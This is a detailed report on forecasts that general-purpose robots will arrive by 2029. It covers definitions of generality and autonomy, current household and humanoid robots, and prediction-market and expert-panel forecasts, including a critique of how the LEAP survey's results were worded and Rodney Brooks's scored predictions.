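# Will general-purpose robots arrive by 2029? The forecasts and the evidence

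## What counts as a general-purpose robot, and as its arrival

A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks, with objects and in places that were absent from its training, without engineers rebuilding or reprogramming it for each task. Nearly all working robots do only one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, in a setting their makers know in advance. Roboticists have long wanted to build general-purpose robots. Forecasters have lately put dates on their arrival, partly because developers now train robots with methods borrowed from chatbots, and partly because companies have begun taking orders for household robots with arms, hands and legs.

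Forecasters often mean different things by "general-purpose robots by 2029". One might mean that a robot will have been filmed clearing up a kitchen, and another that one kitchen in ten will have a robot. One forecast can therefore be right while the other is wrong by a decade.

### Narrow and general

Rivière and Denain (2026) use a factory arm as their example of a narrow robot in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI. The arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A programmer has set every movement beforehand, and the factory keeps everything around the arm the same.

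By comparison, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence tidies bedrooms. It drops clothes into a laundry basket, puts loose items where they belong and makes the bed. The company says it can do this in homes that were not part of its training, after learning from data gathered in about 104 others. Programmers can't write out its movements in advance, because they can't know how a shirt will be lying on the floor. The robot has to find the shirt, pick a place to grip it and adjust when the grip slips. Rivière and Denain note that it often fails on the first try.

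The arm is narrow mostly because of its software and surroundings. The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which includes the welding arm. With a gripper and a new program, the arm can pack boxes, but only because an engineer has adapted it. *On the Horizon* (2026), a technology review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the same standard as this section. A general-purpose robot must handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones that nobody programmed in, and work in settings beyond the factory or laboratory.

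That bar looks reachable to some people because of the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Older robot software passed information between separate modules for seeing, planning and moving, so a coffee cup might have been moved by the time the plan to grasp it was ready. A single network can correct the robot's reach as the cup moves. Developers first train the network on large, varied collections of robot data, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the specific job.

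### Tasks, objects and places

A robot's generality depends on how many tasks it can do, with how many kinds of object, and in how many places.

A robot can be general in some respects but not others. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed warehouse arm, handles objects as varied as books, bottles and bags of sweets, but it does little besides picking and stowing, and it works in a zone closed to people. Robot vacuum cleaners work in millions of different living rooms but only clean floors. A company's demonstration robot might do a dozen chores, but only in the company's own kitchen.

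A task can be new to a robot in several ways. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) start from a simple task such as "put carrot on plate" and change one thing at a time. They call a change visual if it alters the robot's first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if a competent robot would have to move differently. A new tablecloth is only a visual change, a heavier carrot that looks the same is only behavioural, a higher table is both, and swapping the carrot for a courgette is all three. They list 22 kinds of change and complain that each research group tests its own selection. A claim of success "in new kitchens" could therefore mean kitchens with new paint or with a different counter height, and a robot that can handle new paint may still fail when the counter height changes.

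Tasks are the hardest of the three to count. Loading a dishwasher could be one task, or loading the cutlery could count as a second. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, distinguishes coping with variations on a known task from recombining old skills into an entirely new one. Many robots that do several things were trained separately for each. Physical Intelligence, for instance, collected up to nine hours of task-specific data for most items in a set of household challenges. The strict definition counts that as re-engineering. A warehouse owner might happily pay for it, but as Rivière and Denain point out, nobody wants to retrain a household robot after buying new pans. They use "transfer" for success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data, and advise assuming there is none until someone has shown it.

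### How often it works, and who helps

Forecasts tend to leave two further conditions unstated. One is the success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes without a person stepping in. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that loads the dishwasher every evening and succeeds 95% of the time will fail about 18 times a year. Some owners would accept that, but they would probably not accept the 56% success rate that the robot maker Figure published in September 2026 for its humanoids on chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A company that gave credit for partly finished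 tasks would report a higher rate for the same robot.

The other condition is how much a person helps. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "without human intervention", and *Service Robots*, a page by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), applies that definition to a range from partial to full autonomy. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements remotely in real time, is at the bottom of the range. It is useful for surgery and bomb disposal, but it can mislead a forecast of general-purpose robots because a teleoperated robot's generality comes from its operator.

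Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, charges $30 for a humanoid robot to clean a home for up to an hour. Its robots sweep floors, tidy up and take out rubbish in real, unfamiliar flats. They would do rather well on the tests of tasks, objects and places, but a trained operator controls each one while watching through its cameras, according to eKriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*, a Greek news report.

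Teleoperation is also used to train robots before they work on their own, and this does not count against them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who devised those household challenges says that developers teach a new skill by having somebody do the task through the robot hundreds of times, then training a model on the recordings. Autonomy depends on who is steering during the attempt itself, and how often. Giving each robot its own operator moves the labour somewhere else, but fifty robots sharing one operator, on call for the odd jam, would be close to autonomous for most purposes.

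### Four stages of arrival

Arrival can mean a laboratory demonstration, a pilot deployment, a product on sale, or wide use. Loading a dishwasher, which is harder than it sounds, is a good task to follow through all four. Every load is different, and according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the robot must separate dishes from a cluttered stack, turn them the right way up, keep hold of slippery ones and fit them into racks with only about a centimetre of tolerance.

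**A laboratory demonstration** shows that a robot can do a task at least once, in a place its makers chose. Figure released one on 27 January 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, puts the dishes in cabinets, reloads the machine and starts it. It does this in four minutes and 61 actions, without human intervention. The robot lifts the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands are full.

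That is impressive if the account is right. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* lists what Figure left out: the error rate, the number of attempts behind the footage, and any trial in a different kitchen. The dishes were also plastic. Without the error rate or the number of attempts, one good film is compatible with almost any success rate, and errors matter a great deal in a long sequence. If each of the 61 actions succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure spoils the load, the whole sequence succeeds with probability *p*^61. At *p* = 99% that is about 54%, and to reach 95% for the whole load each action has to work about 99.9% of the time. Real robots do somewhat better than this because they can recover from some slips, as Figure says its robot does.

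**A pilot deployment** is real use limited to a few sites, areas or operating conditions. The nearest case for dishwashers is probably Loki Robotics, which says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in corporate buildings for over six months. Loki has shown some dishwasher loading. Rivière and Denain found little public data on how well the robots perform, and Loki reports that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Unlike a film, a pilot can show how often a robot fails with other people's dishes, but only if the company publishes the count.

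**A product on sale** is a robot that an ordinary buyer can order and receive. 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, in late October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes an early press trial in which NEO, controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset, nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The first owners get a robot that does only basic tasks on its own. For unfamiliar tasks, they can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot remotely while the software collects training data.

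**Wide use** means that the robot has become an ordinary thing to own or hire. Robot vacuum cleaners have reached that point, and so have self-driving cars in some cities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes self-driving cars as having reached mass-scale deployment. These are narrow machines, though, and no robot that loads dishwashers is close to wide use. Nobody has agreed on a threshold for general-purpose robots, so a forecast of wide use could mean a million homes or a tenth of all homes.

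Whether a robot that can load a dishwasher has arrived depends on the forecast being judged. Consumers can already order NEO, so a forecast that a household robot would go on sale has come true, but NEO does not yet do unfamiliar chores by itself. Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher without a human controlling it, which is enough to fulfill a forecast about demonstrations. Because it did so in one kitchen, forecasts about unfamiliar kitchens remain unresolved.

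The stages need not come in order. Tau Robotics has paying customers, though its robots are not autonomous. Epoch AI's reviewers use a finer scale, with three grades of laboratory work followed by "pilot deployment" and "production deployment". Production deployment requires regular commercial use of proven economic value. Being available for pre-order does not raise a robot's rating on this scale, which seems right.

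### Humanoids, other bodies and no body

The word "humanoid" means only that a robot has a roughly human shape, though news reports often use it as if it meant a general-purpose robot. For example, a Figure humanoid did one narrow job during a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, fetching sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. It handled more than 90,000 parts, and Market Business News reports that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for it.

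A general-purpose robot does not need a human shape. The case for that shape is that people built stairs, door handles and kitchen cupboards for human bodies. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) accepts this but notes that other kinds of robot do many of the same jobs better, since copying the full range of human movement adds cost and complexity. Physical Intelligence has shown some of the broadest household skills with robotic arms, and the definition would also allow a cart with three arms.

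Even the number of humanoids depends on the definition used. ISO's definition requires a body, head and limbs, and movement that includes travelling on the lower limbs. Companies use the term more loosely. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes R-noid, a machine for packing orders and loading boxes, which its maker sells as a humanoid although it has wheels instead of legs. The number of humanoids shipped is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of general-purpose robots.

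Some forecasts do not require a physical body. A virtual agent is software that perceives and acts in a simulated world or on a computer screen, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a simulated arm around a simulated kitchen. It is not a robot, which Stanford defines as a physical entity that senses and has physical effects. But the term "embodied AI" covers any AI that perceives and acts through a body, and many researchers count simulated bodies. A virtual agent may therefore fulfil a forecast about embodied AI, depending on how the question is worded.

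There are decent reasons for the wide usage. Developers train physical robots in simulation. Figure, for example, trained its humanoid's balance network entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel, before moving it to real machines. Models built for text and images can also now direct hardware. Anthropic, the AI developer, had general models supervise vision-language-action models on robot arms. The strongest supervisors improved results on tasks that the arm's own model could not do alone, but on the other tasks even these pairs did slightly worse than the arm's model by itself. Progress in virtual agents is therefore some evidence about robots, but it is weaker than it looks because simulations often miss the unpredictability of physical settings.

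### What "by 2029" means

In this report, "by 2029" means before 1 January 2030, the date on which several of the forecasting questions close. That leaves a little over three years from October 2026. The phrase can also mean "before 2029 begins", which would shorten that time by almost a third.

A first convincing demonstration in an unfamiliar kitchen could come as late as December 2029 and still meet the deadline. But wide use by then would require a dependable product well before that, because factories would have to build the robots and households would have to buy them.

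## Forecasts by expert panels, forecasting platforms and individual roboticists

Forecasters have put the chance of a general-purpose robot before 2030 between 27% and 74%. Much of that spread comes from asking about different robots. The 74% is for a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn tasks from video, while the 27% is for a machine that can cook competently in any kitchen. The lower forecast is also older, dating from October 2024 rather than July 2026.

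### Manifold's household robot

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, called mana, on questions written by users. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can be read as a probability. On 16 December 2025, the price implied a 49% chance in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st*, whose deadline is the start of 2030. About 640 people had traded on the question.

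The rules are unusually precise. The answer is "yes" if somebody, anywhere in the world, develops a robot that meets four conditions:

- It finds its own way around varied homes, including doorways, several storeys, different floor surfaces and pets, and it handles glassware safely.
- It does at least five complete chores from a list of six: cleaning, laundry, washing up, cooking, plant care and pet care.
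- It adapts to a household's routines and follows specific instructions, for example about cleaning methods.
- It does the work at least as well as most people, takes no more than five times as long, and fails at most 5% of the time. A failure is any error that a person would have to put right.

Independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes must back all this up, and the users must be highly satisfied. The person who wrote the question decides whether the evidence is good enough.

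A robot may skip only one of the six chores, so one that can't cook must be able to do the other five, including looking after the cat. Laundry alone covers sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away. If the judge counted vacuuming and mopping as two chores, a much simpler robot could reach five, but the words "complete chores" suggest the stricter reading.

The time limit is easier to meet. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so some are already fast enough. A slow robot can also be useful in a home, since it can work while the owner is out.

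Reliability is probably the hardest condition to meet. If failures are independent, a robot that just met the 95% threshold and did five different chores a day would finish all five without help on about 77% of days (0.95^5). Its owner would have to step in every four or five days. Figure's humanoids have a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes. To qualify, they would have to cut their failure rate from 44% to 5%, about a ninth of its current level, across a wider range of chores.

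On the other hand, the rules set no maximum price. Traders on Manifold have argued over whether the robot must be on sale. One pointed out that nothing in the text requires it, and another replied that a robot can't have satisfied users unless somebody can buy or lease it. Renting it out or selling it to a few selected customers would probably be enough. One trader called the question very generous because a single robot with a huge computing budget would qualify. Another disagreed because robot makers aren't designing for this checklist. A robot that met every item would probably have to be more capable than the checklist requires.

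The price on Manifold fell from 67% on 17 January 2025 to 52% on 12 July. It was 53% on 24 November and 49% three weeks later. Part of the fall is due to there being less time left. If the chance of success were the same in every year and nothing else had changed, a price of 67% with five years to go would imply about 60% with four years to go. The further drop to 49% needs another explanation. Asked why the price hadn't risen over the past year, one trader answered that timelines had lengthened in general.

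This happened despite new announcements. Figure showed its Figure 03 humanoid that autumn, and one trader claimed that the robot had now been shown doing nearly every part of the laundry except ironing. Other traders were unconvinced, and one replied that an impressive company video may involve very little generalisation.

A price of 49% is also less exact than it looks. In December 2025 a trader had a standing offer to buy 10,000 mana's worth of "yes" shares at 46%, and said they would pay up to 70% if they had unlimited mana. An offer that large keeps the price from falling below 46% until other traders sell enough shares to fill it. Another confident trader had run out of money and could not bet more. The market is still good evidence that informed amateurs were roughly evenly split at the end of 2025, but it is too imprecise for differences of a few points to mean much. It also can't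 reflect anything from 2026, such as Figure's dishwasher film in January or its 56% in September.

### Metaculus's dates

Metaculus is a forecasting platform without betting. Its users enter probabilities, or a spread of dates for "when" questions, and the site combines them. One question is when a "reliable and general household robot" will be developed, the same phrase Manifold uses. On 17 November 2025 the median answer from 53 forecasters was August 2032, according to the list of related forecasts beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The middle half of the distribution ran from 24 April 2029 to June 2038.

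Those dates imply a probability of roughly 30% by the end of 2029. The forecasters put 25% on dates before late April 2029 and another 25% on the 40 months after that. If they spread the second 25% evenly, about five points of it fall in the rest of 2029. Manifold's price in the same month was 53%.

Disagreement about robots probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two sites have different rules and judges, so they could rule differently on questions with similar titles. The question format may also matter, because spreading probability over every future year forces forecasters to think about the late 2030s, while answering yes or no by 2030 doesn't. The crowd of 53 people is also small, and some of them may not have reviewed their forecasts recently.

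Another forecast on the same list, about when a machine will match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, may also show that medians on long-running questions can lag behind the news. Its 219 forecasters had a median of 30 March 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 28 April 2025 and 7 January 2030. The first of those dates had already passed by November 2025, so either forecasters were giving a 25% chance that the event had already happened without anyone resolving the question, or many of them had not updated their forecasts.

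Stricter questions get later dates or lower odds. On the page with the list, eighteen forecasters gave a median of July 2041 for a robot, on sale to the public, that can change a baby's nappy reliably and safely without help. That is about nine years later than the forecast for the household robot. Barnett, in *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, asked Metaculus users about cooking in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030, and 296 of them put the probability at 27% in October 2024. That is close to the 30% for the household robot, although the cooking forecast is a year older. The similarity is a little surprising, because a robot could be good at several chores without being able to cook.

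Metaculus forecasters seem to expect households to buy humanoid robots before they are reliable. In October 2025, 23 forecasters estimated in *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) that about 3.5 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. The median forecast date for a reliable one is well over a year later.

### A robot under $20,000 that learns from video

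The most optimistic of these forecasts has also risen the fastest. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers robots that can learn new tasks via video and cost under $20,000. The probability rose from 45% in November 2025 to 74% by 21 July 2026, when the question had 112 forecasters.

The price condition looks close to being met. 1X sells NEO for $20,000, which just misses "under $20,000", and Metaculus users commenting on the question note that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less. They also cite cheap models from the Chinese maker Unitree and a collapse in humanoid prices as Chinese factories move to mass production. The outcome therefore depends mainly on two looser terms, "general-purpose" and "capable of learning new tasks via video".

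"Learning from video" could mean several things. In the demanding version, an owner shows the robot one clip of somebody descaling a kettle, and the robot can then do it. In a weaker version, which developers are already pursuing, the maker trains the robot's model on thousands of hours of internet video before it leaves the factory, and the owner never shows it anything. A judge would probably have to answer "yes" well before 2030 under the weaker version, but might not under the demanding one.

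Users list this vagueness, as "resolution criteria uncertainties", among the reasons for a higher probability. That makes sense as a reason to expect a lenient ruling, but it isn't evidence that robots will be better. Their other labels make less sense. Of the 14 arguments at the top of the page, 13 are tagged "increases likelihood", including the claim that unreliable actuators and safety certification are delaying adoption. The only argument tagged as lowering the odds is that complex tasks still need human teleoperation for training.

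It is hard to tell how much of the rise from 45% to 74% reflects robots getting better at learning. One of the listed reasons, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 release *A Steerable Model with Emergent Capabilities*, concerns generality, but several others concern only manufacturing costs. Without a Manifold price from the summer of 2026, nobody can tell whether confidence in a *reliable* robot rose over the same months.

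### One robot, several verdicts

Suppose that in December 2029 a company starts selling a robot for $18,000. It learns new chores from video and works in unfamiliar homes, but it fails at one chore in five. Each question would probably resolve as follows.

| Question | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video (Metaculus) | Yes | It is on sale, cheap enough and learns from video. The title sets no success rate. |
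| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 (Manifold) | No | It fails 20% of the time, and the limit is 5%. |
| Date of a reliable, general household robot (Metaculus) | Still open | One failure in five is hard to call reliable. |
| Competent cook in any kitchen before 2030 (Barnett) | Probably no | It would have to cook far better than it does other chores. |
| Robot on sale that can change a nappy (Metaculus) | Still open | Nobody would call that failure rate safe for a baby. |

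A newspaper could fairly report in January 2030 that general-purpose robots had arrived, and another could fairly report that they had not.

Small changes to the robot would change only some of the answers. If it cost $25,000, the answer to the price question would become "no", but the answer to Manifold's question would stay the same. If it failed only 4% of the time, it would pass Manifold's reliability test, but timing would still be a problem. The rules require credible documentation before 1 January 2030, and a December launch would leave only a few weeks for independent reviews. To satisfy Manifold's judge, a robot probably has to be in real homes by early or mid-2029.

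How the robot dealt with chores it couldn't finish would also matter. If a remote operator took over for one chore in five, the owner might never notice a failure, but Manifold would still count those chores as failures because a person had to step in. The creator of a related Manifold market, *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, made a similar ruling on 29 October 2025, soon after 1X opened orders for NEO. NEO did not qualify because it was mostly remote-controlled, and the rules required it to work with no human in the loop.

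The example also shows how one person could hold all of these forecasts. Someone who gives 74% to the cheap robot and 49% to the reliable one must give at least a 25% chance that the cheap robot exists and a reliable one does not. With Metaculus's 30% for the reliable robot, that minimum rises to 44%. The forecasts come from different people at different times, so there may be no forecaster who believes this. But together they suggest a cheap, capable robot that often makes mistakes, which resembles an improved version of what 1X and Figure have now.

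### The scenarios of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute invites experts to join its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and surveys them every month, whereas people who bet on Manifold are self-selected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which surveyed 339 experts as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About 35% of the experts work in policy, 22% in computer science, 22% in industry and 20% in economics, with no separate group for robotics.

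In the first round, in mid-2025, the experts read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each covers research, software, creative work and business as well as robots. The robot passages are quite specific:

| Scenario | Robots in homes | Robots in advanced factories |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee, and load and unload a dishwasher, in some modern homes. They are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. | Perform specific, repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability. |
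| Moderate | Do the same jobs in any US home, as fast and as reliably as most people, without guidance. | Adapt to different tasks without extensive reprogramming or new equipment. |
| Rapid | Work in any home in the world, wash up according to local custom and fix plumbing problems they run into, faster and more reliably than most people. | Perform the full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity. |

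A general-purpose robot first appears in the moderate scenario. The slow scenario's household robot needs familiar surroundings, so it is closer to what companies can show today. The hypothetical $18,000 robot would fall between the two, since it can work in unfamiliar homes but is far less reliable than a person.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. Murphy and colleagues count an ability as achieved only if an AI system has it reliably and inexpensively. By "inexpensively" they mean that the computing costs no more than a human professional's pay for the same amount of time, and they don't count the cost of the robot's body. A robot with a million-dollar body and a modest computing bill could therefore satisfy both the moderate scenario and Manifold's rules.

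On average, the experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. The combined 72% for rapid and moderate progress does not necessarily mean that experts see a 72% chance of robots that can work in any American home by the end of 2030. That reading would make LEAP's forecast far more optimistic than Metaculus's.

One reason the sum doesn't work is that the experts had to choose the scenario that matched best overall. Someone who expected AI to write publishable novels and finish week-long programming jobs, but expected robots to stay clumsy, would reasonably have picked "moderate". The instructions explicitly allow for this unevenness, so an expert's choice of scenario is weak evidence of what they think about robots.

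The other reason is that the 23%, the 28% and the 49% aren't probabilities.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The first version of the report, published on 10 November 2025, presented their answer as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid-progress scenario. A predicted share of votes is different from a chance of winning. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

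*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, distinguishes three questions that the report had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other option, and what share of the panel will choose "rapid". The survey asked about the share, a footnote described the panel's most common choice, and the main text reported the result as the chance of rapid progress itself.

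The three can give quite different numbers even for somebody who reasons perfectly. In an example adapted from titotal's, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also expects that 90% of the panel will vote "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will do so mistakenly if it doesn't. Her expected share of "rapid" votes is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores this kind of answer by squared error, so her best answer is the expected value, 36%. The original report would have presented that as her estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median outcome, 20%, though her belief about AI is 23% in both cases.

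As titotal points out, hardly anybody would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios fill most of three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the question was. Many experts probably just wrote down their own probability of each scenario. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread the question. If most people made his mistake, the original headline was close to right by accident. But nobody knows how many did, so the answers can't be converted back into probabilities.

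The institute's researchers defended the design, saying they need questions with checkable answers to find out which experts forecast well. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Only Bob's prediction of his colleagues' answers would be useful. Karger also argued that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so a flaw in one question out of 18 did little damage.

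The point about scoring is good, and titotal accepts it, but it supports adding a question, not replacing the obvious one. A forecast that half the panel will vote "rapid" could come from someone who thinks the rapid scenario has even odds and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random. titotal suggests asking people directly for their probabilities, then adding a separate question that the institute can score. The researchers did correct the wording in three places, and the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

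*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey that addresses the question more directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents assigned probabilities to very similar scenarios.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

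These are real probabilities, though only of a panel of experts judging a given scenario to be the best match. All three groups were more cautious than LEAP's 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid might suggest. LEAP surveyed a different mix of people, so the better wording may explain only part of the difference. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. Among AI experts, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%. Robotics is still only one of five areas in each scenario, so a 47% chance of moderate progress isn't a 47% chance of a robot that can load any dishwasher in America.

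Opinion may have shifted since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's overall impact between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026.

### Whether "slow" is slow enough

The slow scenario already includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, so an expert who expected no such robots by 2030 had no lower option to choose. The commenter who first spotted the error thought that presenting this as the slow case might have pulled everyone's answers upwards, and put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

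The complaint has some merit. Metaculus's median forecast for a household robot fell in 2032, though for a much more reliable machine than the slow scenario requires. The commenter also cited an expert panel from 2020 and 2021 that estimated how much of the time people spend on various chores could be automated within ten years. The estimate for washing dishes was 47%. This figure is hard to interpret, because a robot that can do half the washing up may be useless, but it suggests that experts then regarded dish-washing robots around 2030 as an open question.

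But "under one in a thousand" looks far too low for the robot part of the scenario. Less than two months after that exchange, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself. If that robot could work slowly in a few real homes with tidy kitchens and occasional help from an operator, it would do much of what the scenario describes, though it would also have to make coffee. Whether it would do all this reliably is uncertain, and the reliability required is somewhat unclear, because the scenario permits occasional human guidance while the general rules require an AI to be about as reliable as a professional.

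Karger and colleagues cite a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform humans at *all* tasks. The median answer was 2047. That target is much harder than building a general-purpose robot because it includes the most difficult physical work people do, so someone could accept the date and still expect a robot to be doing the laundry in 2029.

### Individual forecasts and the interests behind them

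Individuals who build, finance or write about robots tend to give vaguer forecasts than the platforms do, and many have money at stake.

Fortune's *Home robots* reports that in August 2026 the chief executive of a listed company known for its backflipping robots said robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment". The phrase refers to the point at which an AI product suddenly becomes useful to millions of people. His company's shares had risen 460%, so he had good reason to encourage the excitement, and his warning deserves more weight than a boast would. He could still have been managing investors' expectations. "Years" is also too vague to place the moment before or after 2029, since it could mean 2028 or 2036.

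Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, has been more specific about timing. The same commenter on titotal's article quotes him as saying that a general-purpose humanoid for household chores needs progress in both hardware and AI models, "which should take about another decade", or until roughly 2035. Jonas is not a roboticist, and his customers are investors, but he has a reputation for optimism about AI and robots. His forecast is therefore some reason to think Manifold's 49% by 2030 is too high. But he may have been thinking of a robot that ordinary families can afford, which Manifold's question doesn't require.

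At the other extreme, Rintamaki believed, in *The One Nine Thesis*, that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. ("One nine" is engineers' slang for 90%.) He called the claim very provocative and conceded that robots had reached neither that speed nor that reliability, and that the available tests were primitive. He reasoned that developers had many ways to improve robots at once, including large-scale simulation, internet video and first-person recordings, so they didn't need to rely on paying large numbers of people to produce training data.

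With less than three months to go, Rintamaki's forecast looks likely to be wrong. Figure, one of the best-funded companies in the field, had a 56% success rate on ordinary chores. The comparison is not exact, because Rintamaki was writing about handling objects and Figure counted whole chores. Even if his forecast came true, a robot with a 90% success rate would fail twice as often as Manifold's rules allow.

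The traders on Manifold are mostly anonymous and bet only play money, but two of them expressed the underlying disagreement clearly. One argued that software is the only real obstacle, since a person operating a robot by remote control can already do nearly all the chores on the list, so the hardware must be good enough. The other argued that the software problems are irrelevant because the hardware is too unreliable. He wrote that nobody has built a home device with three motors in series that is as dependable as a household appliance. Robots break down because of dirty sensors, worn grippers and frayed cables, and kitchens add airborne grease.

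Tau Robotics' teleoperated cleaning service partly supports the first trader's view, since the hardware can evidently do at least some of the work. But the company can repair its machines between these short visits, whereas a household robot would have to keep working for years in someone's kitchen.

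## How earlier predictions about robots turned out

Predictions of when robots will arrive have usually been too early, in some cases by decades. Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps one of the longest public records of such predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050.

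Many readers thought the list was gloomy. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, and that when he was wrong, he had usually been too optimistic.

### Brooks's robots

Most of the items are no-earlier-than predictions, so Brooks claims only that something will not happen before a stated year. A few also have a "by" year. Brooks went through the whole list again in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. These are the main robot items, with his verdicts from the two reviews.

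| Robot | Prediction in 2018 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030; by 2040 ("I hope!") | Open. Progress on jointed hands has been very slow. |
| Gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Open. No demonstration yet. |
| Carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration. Brooks has marked the 2028 date correct. |
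| Helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks has marked it correct. |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks's earliest dates for hands and for the expensive home robot are both 2030, just after the 2029 deadline. If he is right, nobody will be able to buy a robot that copes with the stairs and clutter of an ordinary house until at least 2030. Manifold's household robot has to manage several storeys, so the traders who gave it a 49% chance must think either that Brooks is wrong or that such a robot could exist without being on sale.

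In January, Brooks wrote that no home robot had been able to cross a cluttered home with a single step in it. Amazon's Astro and the vacuum cleaner from the start-up Matic navigate well, but neither can climb. He leaves out small four-legged robots, which can climb steps, because he thinks they are unsafe around children and can't do anything else useful. In July he added that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. Two months later, Figure published its results from 30 unfamiliar homes, which weakens that complaint. But the 56% success rate doesn't measure whether the robots could have climbed stairs.

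### Marking your own predictions

Brooks judges his own forecasts, and he isn't neutral. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, and he calls some of the excitement about humanoids delusional. He also knows a great deal about home robots, having co-founded iRobot, which has sold 55 million of them.

The bigger problem is that a no-earlier-than prediction comes true if progress is slow or the event never happens. Somebody who had written "not before 2100" next to every item would have a better record than Brooks. He also gave no probabilities with his dates. "No earlier than 2030" could mean that he saw a 2% or a 30% chance of an earlier arrival, so nobody can compare it directly with a price on Manifold.

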